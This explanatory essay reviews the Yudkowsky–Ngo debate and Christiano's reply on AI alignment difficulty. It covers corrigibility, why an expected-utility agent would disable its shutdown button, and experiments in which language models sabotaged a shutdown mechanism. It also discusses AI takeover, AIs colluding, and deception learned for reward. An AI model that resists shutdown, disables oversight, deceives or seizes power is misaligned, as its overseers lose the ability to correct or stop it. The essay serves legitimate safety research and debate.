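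Thornley seems to be right that the theorems don't show that every capable agent must have a single utility function. But his agent still avoids waste rather well. Incomplete preferences wouldn't much reassure someone worried about AI systems that are very effective at getting what they aim for, unless the gaps in those preferences were in useful places.

Another objection, which matters more for neural networks, is that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, sets this out in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A robot that only twitches is maximising the utility of exactly that series of twitches. Somebody who pays an airline to fly out and back ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has tricked them. So you can't conclude from coherence alone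 that a system will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Rohin Shah had made this point earlier. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that coherence puts no pressure on a system that has no preferences of the relevant kind.

The pessimists reply that training tends to remove the losing trades, because developers train systems to get results in the world and a system that keeps losing apples gets worse results. Yudkowsky thinks many small corrections like this add up to something close to expected utility, even though no part of the system checks for it. In his notes of 12 September 2021, Soares compared a good plan, whose actions support each other, to a laser, in which all the light points the same way. The actions in a bad plan get in each other's way. He added that the theorems place no constraint on which way the laser points, which is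 why he worries.

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices fitted a single utility function better. Their choices also followed expected utility more closely when the outcomes were uncertain. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between attempts. The models' errors varied more the longer they spent reasoning and acting, and in several settings larger models were more erratic than smaller ones.

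These results are compatible, because a model could have very consistent preferences over outcomes and still behave erratically on a long task. Behaviour on long tasks probably matters more for Yudkowsky's argument, since those tasks require the model to follow a consistent plan.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent with a fixed utility function might expect a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button, with a 50% chance that someone will. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it can disable the button, and doing so lowers its utility by 1, it gets 9, so it disables the button. An agent with no fear of death would still do this, because it gets less done when it is off.

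You could try to fix this by giving the agent some utility for being shut down. If you give it 12, it will do better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If you give it 6, leaving the button alone is worth 8 and disabling it is still worth 9, so it resists. If you give it exactly 10, it is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button takes any resources, the agent does better by letting it break. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worked through problems of this kind in *Corrigibility* and didn't find a complete solution. Yudkowsky remembered a roomful of people at a workshop spending several days on increasingly complicated proposals, all of which failed.

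Soares's laser analogy helps explain why this is awkward. A plan that can reach a difficult target has to correct for whatever gets in its way, as a laser might have to refocus in fog. Someone who shuts the system down also gets in the plan's way, so you need a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except interference from the system's operators. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy, which he didn't often do in these logs.

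The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested making the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), who include Russell, analysed the idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −10 to the person it works for. It can go ahead, or it can let the person decide whether to switch it off first, which is worth 0. These are expected utilities for some invented numbers:

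| Chance that the action is good | Go ahead | Let a perfect judge decide | Let a judge who errs 1 time in 20 decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 60%, the agent does much better by leaving the button alone, because the person knows something it doesn't. At 99%, it has almost nothing left to learn, so it does better by ignoring a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Ignoring the person does no harm if the agent has learned the right goal. But people mostly want a shutdown button for when something has gone wrong, and that could include the way the agent learns what they want, which could leave it 99% sure and mistaken.

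This arithmetic is about agents with utility functions, but nobody writes a utility function into a language model. Developers train it to follow instructions, among other things, and "let us shut you down" is an instruction. Yudkowsky had already dismissed one version of this reply in November 2021. He imagined a paper about a system that couldn't plan for anything it hadn't already experienced. The researchers in his example never trained the system on shutdowns, then found that it hadn't learned to avoid them. He is right that such a paper would reveal little about systems that can plan, but it is less clear how much planning a system needs to do before his argument applies.

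Language models are now advanced enough for people to test this. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Some did so in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to interfere.

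That looks a lot like the agent with the button, but conflicting instructions could also explain it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the tasks, the models they tested stopped resisting. Those models may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. That is still a problem if you need the button to work, but it is different from a stable preference for staying on.

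Thornley thinks that gaps in an agent's preferences could help. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Shutting down early and shutting down late would then be like the egg and the album, and the agent wouldn't give up anything to swap one for the other. In 2021, Yudkowsky complained about people who avoid the shutdown exercise by announcing that their agent won't use expected utility. Thornley does something similar, but he names the condition he is dropping and shows that the agent doesn't lose money without it. It is still unclear whether anyone can train a highly capable system to have preferences like these.

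### The planner that considers only hypothetical problems

Ngo came up with the last example himself, on 8 September. It is a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from the situation to the goal. The system is given only imaginary situations. Ngo thought that such a system makes consequentialist plans without being a consequentialist, because it isn't trying to achieve anything in the situation it is actually in.

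Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was coherent to imagine and would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent with its own goals, though still dangerous. He then proposed a thought experiment in which the same planner, with nothing inside it changed, is given a description of the real world. It now outputs plans that would work in the real world, although it hasn't acquired any new drives. Soares pointed out that the planner still only describes its plans, and something else has to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that it was one line of code away from carrying them out itself. Developers have since turned language models into agents in roughly this way, by running them in a loop with access to a computer.

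Soares argued in his notes that it hardly matters where a plan comes from. He imagined a start-up plan that makes almost everyone who follows it rich. To work that reliably, the plan would need instructions for dealing with whatever came up, perhaps including superhumanly good ways to find and put pressure on a competitor's psychological weak points. You might reasonably be nervous about this plan even if you had found it in the street.

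One objection is that people can read a plan before they follow it. Ngo suggested a planner that outputs only a short, high-level description, which would leave less room for manipulating the reader. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program like that, one that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" In his view, the danger comes from how hard it is to think of the plan. People would need the AI only for a plan they couldn't think of themselves, and to find such a plan the system would have to understand a great many complicated things.

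This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a plan is safe because it is only text, but it is a weaker answer to what Ngo actually said. A planner that only solves the stated problem has no reason to hide a trap in its answer, while an agent with its own goals might have one. Most of the danger from such a planner would come from the people who use it and from side effects they forgot to rule out. Yudkowsky also doubted that gradient descent would produce a planner of this kind, even if developers trained it only on hypothetical problems. But that is a claim about training, and someone could fully understand the exercise and still reject the claim.

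### Understanding a concept and applying it

The same is true of the other four ideas. You can understand what consequentialism is and still think that a particular system has very little of it. Yudkowsky thought this about GPT-2, and nobody would say that he lacked the concept. If Ngo says something similar about a more capable system, you can't tell from that alone whether he failed to understand the idea or understood it and came to a different conclusion about the system from Yudkowsky's.

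Physics has plenty of cases like this. Someone who has just learned that heat doesn't flow from cold things to hot things by itself might conclude that fridges are impossible. If a friend points out that the fridge is plugged in, explaining thermodynamics to them again won't answer the objection.

You can find out whether someone has a concept by asking them to explain it or to recognise it in a new case, but to find out whether it applies to a neural network, you have to study the network, or at least how people train it. Soares's notes suggest that he and Ngo disagreed mostly about whether the concepts apply to neural networks. Soares admitted that AI systems had got further by memorising shallow patterns than he had expected, and that GPT had surprised him. He still predicted that such systems would be too weak either to save the world or to destroy it, and he thought this was close to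 their main disagreement. More exercises with apples and oranges wouldn't have helped either of them find out whether that prediction was right.

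## How did Richard Ngo respond?

At first, Ngo tried to help Yudkowsky get his view across. When they got stuck on 5 September 2021 on what theorem-proving has in common with manipulating people, Ngo offered to summarize Yudkowsky's position as he understood it, though he wasn't optimistic that this would help. He also suggested comparing their predictions of what AI could do over the next few years, but Yudkowsky didn't take that up.

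Three days later, after hearing the comparison with perpetual motion, Ngo said he could turn off "skeptical-discussion-mode" and turn on "learning-mode". He asked where Yudkowsky's belief had come from and what the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans was. He mentioned a LessWrong post that recommends explaining a thing from as many angles as possible in the hope that one works. He also guessed at the mistake Yudkowsky wanted him to avoid, suggesting that perhaps people thought they understood the idea and were therefore entitled to reject it, or found the explanation confusing and concluded that the idea was confused. Yudkowsky said it was more that people kept inventing new perpetual motion machines.

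Within the hour, Yudkowsky said the belief came partly from his unpublished time-travel story. This explains how he came to see the pattern, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect it in a trained neural network. Someone can try to learn and still fail, so Ngo's efforts don't refute the inferential distance explanation, but they make it hard to argue that he wasn't listening.

### A bias in the other direction

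When Yudkowsky told him that ignorance had biased his estimates, Ngo answered that ignorance also makes people lump separate abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed that it can. Ngo then argued that people were doing this with intelligence and the pursuit of goals. He thought that humans pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution built into them, and that without those we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns.

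Ngo gave two reasons why an AI might turn out differently from humans. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving, while an AI can spend its training on maths problems. Humans also pass through what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes can't carry everything that parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world afresh. Ngo thought this made people better at new tasks and more inclined to act on goals of their own. Yudkowsky accepted both differences.

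Ngo then said that evolution had done very little to make human brains good at science. He concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that does science as well as Einstein than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed with "the literal truth" of this in a broad sense, but said Ngo would keep overestimating how far an AI could get in science without the abilities needed to take over the world until he knew what the two tasks had in common.

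That only repeats the original charge. If ignorance can either raise or lower an estimate, you need to know which effect is stronger before you can correct for it, and neither of them could measure that. Yudkowsky could have settled the matter by explaining the theory that connects the two tasks, but he had just said he didn't know how to convey it.

Yudkowsky had a better reply, about what people would do with such an AI. He thought somebody would have to perform a "pivotal act", his term for using an aligned AI to do something that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If an AI that did only pure mathematics or pattern recognition were enough for this, he said, it would instantly become the main direction for research. Ngo suggested a breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this was among the worst choices, because the AI would have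 to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this was a crux for him. Even if everything Ngo had said about evolution was right, a fairly safe AI might still be unable to do what was needed.

### Too much trust in one abstraction

On 8 September, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo distrusted his abstractions because Ngo didn't understand them. They met again on 14 September and spent about the first forty minutes discussing this. Ngo's example was recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated in 2008. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had focused too much on this powerful idea and too little on how such ideas become messier when applied to the real world.

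Yudkowsky said that "the world is messy" tells you very little unless you can say which outcome the mess makes more likely. Ngo thought he could, since he believed the mess makes the abstraction less likely to apply.

Yudkowsky then gave his own account of what had gone wrong, in which he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He compared it to a company that worries about scaling its app to a million users, but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write the app. The company wasn't wrong about scaling, but it never got that far. Similarly, AI developers had made progress by using thousands of specialised chips, without any self-improvement.

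Ngo replied that this kind of argument has the hidden premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. He said the argument is incorrect once you include that premise. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to say such premises out loud.

Ngo used this concession to argue that the step from consequentialism to extinction relies on the same premise, and that the chance of another surprise weakens that premise, even if nobody knows what the surprise will be. If someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the thing to think about.

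Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for this by talking about miracles. He thought it was reasonable to expect another revolution before AGI, but not to expect it to deliver the particular benefits you need. He compared expecting those benefits to hoping you will win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible probability, so he searched the transcript and found that Yudkowsky had told people to hold their minds open for one. Yudkowsky put the chance of a miracle saving everyone at less than 10%, largely because nobody seemed ready to take advantage of it. Ngo said he was now significantly less sure how much they disagreed about AI cognition.

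The lottery comparison works against someone who is counting on one specific thing to prevent catastrophe. Ngo said he had in mind a broad range of ways in which Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism, which is harder to dismiss. But it doesn't justify much optimism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 95% if consequentialism describes the first dangerous AIs well, and 50% if it doesn't. If you are 90% sure that it does, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 91%. If you are only 60% sure, it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Ngo's objection can lower your estimate from 91% to 77%, which most people would still consider very bad.

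Some of the trouble that morning came from a misunderstanding of the word "you" rather than from deep concepts. Ngo raised the case of an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky said you could see honour as helping to steer a path through time to a destination. Ngo objected that people often don't see their principles that way, and they argued about human self-knowledge for several minutes. Ngo had taken "you" to mean the agent, but then realised that Yudkowsky meant someone watching the agent.

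### Asking for an advance prediction

After a break, Ngo asked a question that he meant to be quick but that took fifty minutes. He asked to what extent the predictive successes of economics counted as evidence for expected utility theory, and whether the theory had predicted anything else. He was looking for advance predictions, which are claims that someone derives from a theory before making the observation that checks them.

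Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence than anything in economics, because "protein blobs" trained to run around the savannah also went to the Moon. This shows that human abilities reach far beyond the tasks that evolution selected for, but not that expected utility is the reason. You would also expect Moon landings if language and culture were mainly responsible for those abilities, and Ngo put forward a theory of that kind eleven days later.

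Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had usually made shallower predictions that covered the same ground. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. A sceptic, whom he called Simplicio, objects that this is common sense, not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thought such sceptics don't see how things could have been otherwise. If evolution hadn't shaped our minds, he argued, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Ngo agreed that most of what a good theory predicts will already be known. But he said people had also derived new predictions from evolution, and he thought expected utility should also yield new predictions if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky said.

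Ngo asked Yudkowsky for predictions. Yudkowsky first predicted that an AI trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are. Nobody could check that yet, so Ngo asked again. Yudkowsky then predicted that people will want some things more than others, and will prefer to do what they think is likely to get them those things. He also predicted that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it.

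Ngo found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can verify yet, but give no new insight into things they can. Yudkowsky said the theory made the same kind of claim about both. Ngo answered that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky said this was false, because any theory can do it only "in the hands of a fallible agent" who derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo pointed out that they were arguing precisely about whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly.

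An observation supports a theory if it is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false. For a perfect reasoner, it doesn't matter whether the prediction or the observation comes first. Yudkowsky is right about this, so he can count ordinary human behaviour as evidence. Ngo was worried about people, who easily persuade themselves that a theory they like implies what they already know. He said that when a theory fits the existing data beautifully, it is very easy to overestimate how much the data favour it. Almost the only reliable protection science has against this is to make predictions that could turn out false, and Yudkowsky didn't seem concerned about doing without them.

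Yudkowsky said he had covered this in the Sequences. He said that, in his experience, people use the lack of advance predictions as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology and some very predictable dangers of AGI. Ngo answered that many other people had applied evolutionary psychology where it didn't belong, and that it is very hard to tell who has done so without asking them for predictions.

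Yudkowsky next argued that there are "only two major datapoints" about general optimisers, natural selection and humans. In his view, people can either try to reason validly from those two or claim to be too modest for that while relying on other theories they haven't stated. Ngo replied that if there are only two examples, a theory of intelligent agency ought to have predicted something about them that people didn't already know.

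Expected utility theory has been tested on people, and it failed some of the tests. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised choices between lotteries in which many people violate the theory's independence condition. Yudkowsky can account for this, because he thinks humans only imperfectly approximate the ideal structure. He may well be right, but the more departures a theory allows, the harder it is to find out that it is wrong.

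They also argued about what should count as a prediction. Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. When Yudkowsky asked for one from probability, Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. If you toss 100 fair coins, you should get between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time, which you can check. Yudkowsky said that in that case he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, including the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy, and not very relevant to what happens inside an AGI.

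The two cases aren't quite alike, since a rule for when to stop searching is about what you ought to do, and the calculation about coins is a prediction of what you will see. But Yudkowsky had a point, because the theorem can't be used to predict anything about real coins without assuming that they are fair and independent. What a deep theory has to provide was therefore less clear than Ngo suggested.

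Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions that no other theory made, but suggested that this was like wishing for ten billion dollars. He compared his position to being lost in a forest without an experimentally tested theory of forests. He would try to work out which way is north, and walk with less confidence than if he had a map. He added that political superforecasters make good predictions about much murkier matters, often without a clearly stated theory. This was an awkward example, because people trust superforecasters for their record of advance predictions.

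Ngo replied that he thought humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory that implies we are lost were relevant. Soares noticed they were going in a circle and suggested that each try to paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful for him to type out. They moved on to politics instead.

Yudkowsky gave a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks his theory has no evidence behind it. But he didn't produce a successful prediction of the kind Ngo asked for, and he more or less admitted that he didn't have one. That left the question of how confident you can be without one, and Yudkowsky mostly said that he had already made the necessary adjustment.

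### Selective scepticism

About an hour later, Yudkowsky returned to the subject to complain. Ngo had asked for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which argues that AI's impact will build up gradually. Yudkowsky wondered whether it had occurred to Ngo to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. According to him, much of the essay explains why nobody should expect those theories to fit even the known rate of progress in human evolution. He said he had a bad taste in his mouth because "certain sentences tend to be uttered on incredibly selective occasions".

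Ngo didn't reply to this before the session ended. He could have said that he had asked Yudkowsky to criticise the essay and hadn't cited it as proof, and that an uncertain view needs less support than a confident one. Even so, he had just spent most of an hour demanding predictions based on one theory, and there is no sign in the log that he had asked for any based on its rival.

Ngo had made a similar complaint himself that afternoon. Yudkowsky expected governments to be incompetent about AGI, and cited the American regulators who stopped hospitals from using their own covid tests. Ngo said you could instead conclude from covid that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk. Yudkowsky said this wasn't sane, and Soares told him to be careful. Ngo explained that he wasn't forecasting this, but wanted to show that Yudkowsky seemed to be picking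 the pessimistic interpretations. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast such severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky said that he hadn't forecast them, or even realised they were an option.

At the end of the session, Ngo said he now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, but "I haven't yet changed my mind much". He thought this was plausibly because he hadn't taken the time to absorb those views. He expected his opinions to shift once he had, though probably not most of the way toward Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky says he makes such changes at once, without doing the homework, so he could fairly have asked why Ngo didn't do the same.

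### Ngo's own case

On 25 September Ngo shared a document setting out his own beliefs, which MIRI later published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's. Programs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less general intelligence than people had thought necessary. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

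Yudkowsky commented that he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but he was less willing to accept that one might design nanomachines that protein-based factories could build. Both views allow for the proof, so it wouldn't be evidence for one over the other.

Ngo also rejected a sharp line between memorising patterns and being intelligent. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to understand them at a higher level and work out some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that this view "loses points for being post-hoc", because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI's GPT models appeared. That partly answers the charge that he asked for advance predictions only from other people. Yudkowsky agreed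 with the argument about memorising, but said it didn't follow that systems built like GPT could keep deepening their understanding until they matched humans.

Yudkowsky often points to the huge gap between what chimps and humans can do as a sign that intelligence can increase suddenly. Ngo doubted that human thinking had changed fundamentally, because our brains are so similar to those of chimps and the change didn't take very long. He thought three smaller differences could explain the gap. Humans have bigger brains. They have a range of small adaptations, such as infants' attention to language, that make them much better at learning from others. They also grow up surrounded by a rich culture. On this view, chimps are fairly intelligent, but they didn't evolve to apply their intelligence to technology. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so later systems can't make a sudden gain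 by discovering it.

Ngo thought it would follow that an AI trained only to answer questions would find it hard to act in the world, much as a chimp would find it hard to do science. Beth Barnes doubted this, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimps and doing science. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for her point to help Yudkowsky. Barnes said she had just been disagreeing with Ngo, not trying to help Yudkowsky.

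Ngo also listed some predictions. If chimps had our adaptations for learning from others and a human upbringing, they could do many manual jobs. A species with the general intelligence of chimps, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to the forest, would outdo humans at science. These predictions clarify his position, but they are no more useful as tests than Yudkowsky's predictions, which he had rejected, because nobody is going to breed either animal.

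Ngo complained that Yudkowsky had no compelling rival explanation of the gap. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't going to win the debate by correctly listing what GPT-like systems would need to become AGI, because publishing that wouldn't benefit the world. He also preferred not to offer a convincing but wrong argument in its place. Ngo apologised for assuming that Yudkowsky had no detailed picture.

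Earlier, Yudkowsky had said he didn't know how to get his concepts across, but here he was also withholding part of what he believed. That may have been responsible, but it's unfair to blame a listener for lacking a concept that the teacher has decided to keep secret. In a log that MIRI published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the problem, and Ngo asked how they should proceed if explaining the difference between chimps and humans would be the wrong move.

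Ngo also asked how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" about it.

### What changed Ngo's mind

By the end of his September document, Ngo thought the risk from AI was higher than he had before the debate, because he had become more worried about governments. He said he had found the arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected", so his change of view is little evidence that the pessimists had got their concepts across.

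Ngo had ranked ways of reducing the risk by how much competent effort they would take, on a scale from banning chemical weapons through the Apollo programme to the Second World War. He guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as a chemical weapons ban. Yudkowsky thought it would take effort closer to that of the First World War, because AI, unlike chemical weapons, is profitable. Carl Shulman agreed that it would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, and Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards his view. Ngo expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into covid, and concluded that this wasn't enough to justify his initial optimism.

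Ngo changed his mind without homework exercises, after writing down how hard various policies would be and comparing that with what governments usually manage. He may still have lacked some of the concepts he needed, but the argument clearly persuaded him without his having to learn a new one.

He gave a fuller account in March 2022, when he spoke to Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than readers of the debate would think. Ngo accepted that an AI has to work out intermediate steps and pursue them in order to follow instructions. He also accepted that people want it to do this with everything except people themselves, and that this exception looks more and more unnatural as AIs become more capable. For him, the core disagreement was "how tight is this abstraction?", and in particular whether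 it still holds for systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

Ngo was hopeful for much the same reason he had given on the first day. An AI might overtake us at mathematics or alignment research before it overtook us at gathering resources and fighting, which evolution had made us good at. He compared studying perfectly rational agents to designing a train by asking what happens to it near the speed of light. He also thought many proposals from researchers closer to machine learning just moved the pressure towards bad goals from one place to another. Yudkowsky says much the same about perpetual motion machines.

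Ngo allowed that the diagnosis might be right. He told Filan that either he didn't understand why Yudkowsky expected claims about extreme intelligence to apply so early, or Yudkowsky was trusting the abstraction too much. He also said he had underestimated how much Yudkowsky's views depend on a few deep ideas that fit together. People kept picking up whichever idea Yudkowsky was explaining at the time and missing the whole. Ngo, Rohin Shah and others had tried hard to find Yudkowsky's precise argument about utility functions and had basically failed. Ngo had come to think that no such argument exists yet, and that Yudkowsky was pointing towards a theory nobody has worked out, as people do in the early days of a science.

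This can support either side. If the theory is real, the moderates do lack something important, and it is nobody's fault that they can't find it in a textbook. But Yudkowsky doesn't have the theory either, so his confidence has to rest on intuitions about what it will contain.

Ngo also told Filan that there were too few short, convincing accounts of the problem for people who know machine learning. Later that year he wrote a paper for that audience. It argues that AI systems trained with current methods could learn to deceive people for reward and to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. He could evidently make a case for serious risk without whatever concepts he lacked.

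Ngo's sharpest criticism of Yudkowsky came in June 2022, in a comment on Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had found it hard to explain his ideas, and Ngo wrote that if he understood them well enough to justify such confidence, "he wouldn't have found that as difficult". Another commenter asked why an expert couldn't have correct intuitions before he could put them into words. Other people may reasonably want an explanation before they believe such an expert, but his own confidence should depend on whether he is right, not on how easily he can persuade them.

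The commenter is correct that someone can have good intuitions without being able to explain them. A strong chess player may be unable to say why a move looks wrong, and you would still be unwise to play it. But chess players find out quickly when their intuitions are bad, and everyone else can look up their results. Nobody had kept a comparable record of Yudkowsky's intuitions about minds. Such a record would have answered Ngo's quick question, even if Yudkowsky wasn't good at explaining his intuitions.

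## How did Paul Christiano respond?

Ngo left that comment under Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the longest reply any of the moderates had written to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Christiano posted it in June 2022, partly in answer to Yudkowsky's list, and said he was writing in the same rambling style. The post lists 19 agreements, followed by 27 disagreements.

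Christiano agrees with several claims that would alarm most people. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power away from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, once AI has a large impact on it. He doubts that there is any reward signal we'd be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise, and says no current alignment plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. In the comments, he put the chance of losing control to AI at something like 20%, rather than 99.99%.

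Christiano introduces the disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and he often doesn't explain why he rejects a claim. But in many of them he makes the same kind of objection, that Yudkowsky has noticed something real but is much too sure of what follows from it.

### Good points and long chains

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that Ngo was missing something about consequentialism. Christiano thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about generalisation (how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training) are roughly right, but "way too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference". He says much the same about Yudkowsky's reasoning on consequentialism, and calls the resulting claims wildly overconfident.

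Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument has five steps, and each is 85% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. The whole chain holds with probability 0.85<sup>5</sup>, or about 44%, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. Someone who finds every step convincing could easily come away 90% sure of the conclusion. This overconfidence is a different problem from missing a concept, because you can understand all five steps and still be right to doubt the chain.

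Christiano also says that Yudkowsky tends to find a consideration that matters in the long run, then assert without much argument that it matters soon. Ngo had objected to something similar. One example is the idea that AI systems will cooperate against people by reading each other's code. Christiano expects early systems to be so messy that they will have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do.

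Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents and whose views are closer to Yudkowsky's, reviewed Christiano's list in December 2023. Kosoy replied that today's AI systems aren't very messy, and that our failure to understand them doesn't mean an AI will fail too. That's a fair point, though it leaves open when an AI will be able to understand them.

Yudkowsky also worries about a drastic shift from training AI systems at low levels of intelligence to operating them at high ones. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually gets smarter. He thinks Yudkowsky is partly betting that the nature of AI will change a lot, and that Yudkowsky would have lost many such bets over the previous ten years if he had made them.

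Yudkowsky replied directly to one of Christiano's points, about training AI to imitate human thought. In the list, Christiano gives this approach something like even odds of being economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that it can produce powerful systems. He said that in the limit it produces a powerful "mesa-optimizer", a system that arises inside the trained network and runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, in this case working out how to imitate people.

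Christiano replied that the question was when this happens. If it happens only after AI has become superhuman at useful work, people could get a lot of help from imitators first. He thought existing language models solved problems overwhelmingly by imitating people who solve problems, and he took each stronger model that still worked this way as weak evidence that the change would come later. He said it was up to Yudkowsky to give an argument, and added, "I know you hate that move, sorry." Both used the concept of a mesa-optimizer without trouble, and their disagreement was about timing.

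They also draw different lessons from evolution. Yudkowsky often points out that natural selection made humans without making them care about spreading their genes. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because people can deliberately shape training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show now. Kosoy answered that a breeder has a much easier start, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AIs don't. The humans being bred might also learn to game the breeders' tests.

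### Learning before the first critical try

In the first item on his list of disagreements, Christiano separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky conflates. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run an AI powerful enough that failure would be irreversible. But he rejects the claim that experiments and failures before then can't teach us anything about alignment. For example, researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, and there are standards for understanding the inside of a network that they can work towards even though nobody can meet them yet.

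Christiano thinks the difficulty is mostly institutional. In most fields, when a product doesn't work, its makers have to keep working on it until it does. But companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem much less.

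Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about something similar years earlier, in an exchange preserved on Arbital. Christiano wanted to turn nearly all the problems on a list of Yudkowsky's into learning problems. If a user tells an AI to paint all the cars pink, the AI would treat this as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. It would learn to avoid huge side effects because people reject plans with them. Yudkowsky expected such things to be hard to learn, and wanted researchers to solve the problems directly.

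Christiano argued that turning a vague philosophical question into a learning problem makes it a precise technical one. He also argued that people in the future will have better learning systems, so it makes sense to leave them whatever learning might solve and work now on whatever it can't. He added that hand-coding has done badly against learning in the past. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how hard the learning problems would be, and hoped they could at least agree that their difficulty was an empirical question.

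Yudkowsky was nervous that nobody would be able to answer the question before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them, and Yudkowsky could reply that the world might end first. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too much like the training problems, and Christiano could reply that a smarter system would cope with greater differences. He wasn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

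This was even-handed of Yudkowsky, because he was describing how he could keep his own view after a good result. It also explains the later argument, in which Christiano can list many experiments but Yudkowsky doubts whether any of them resembles the case that matters.

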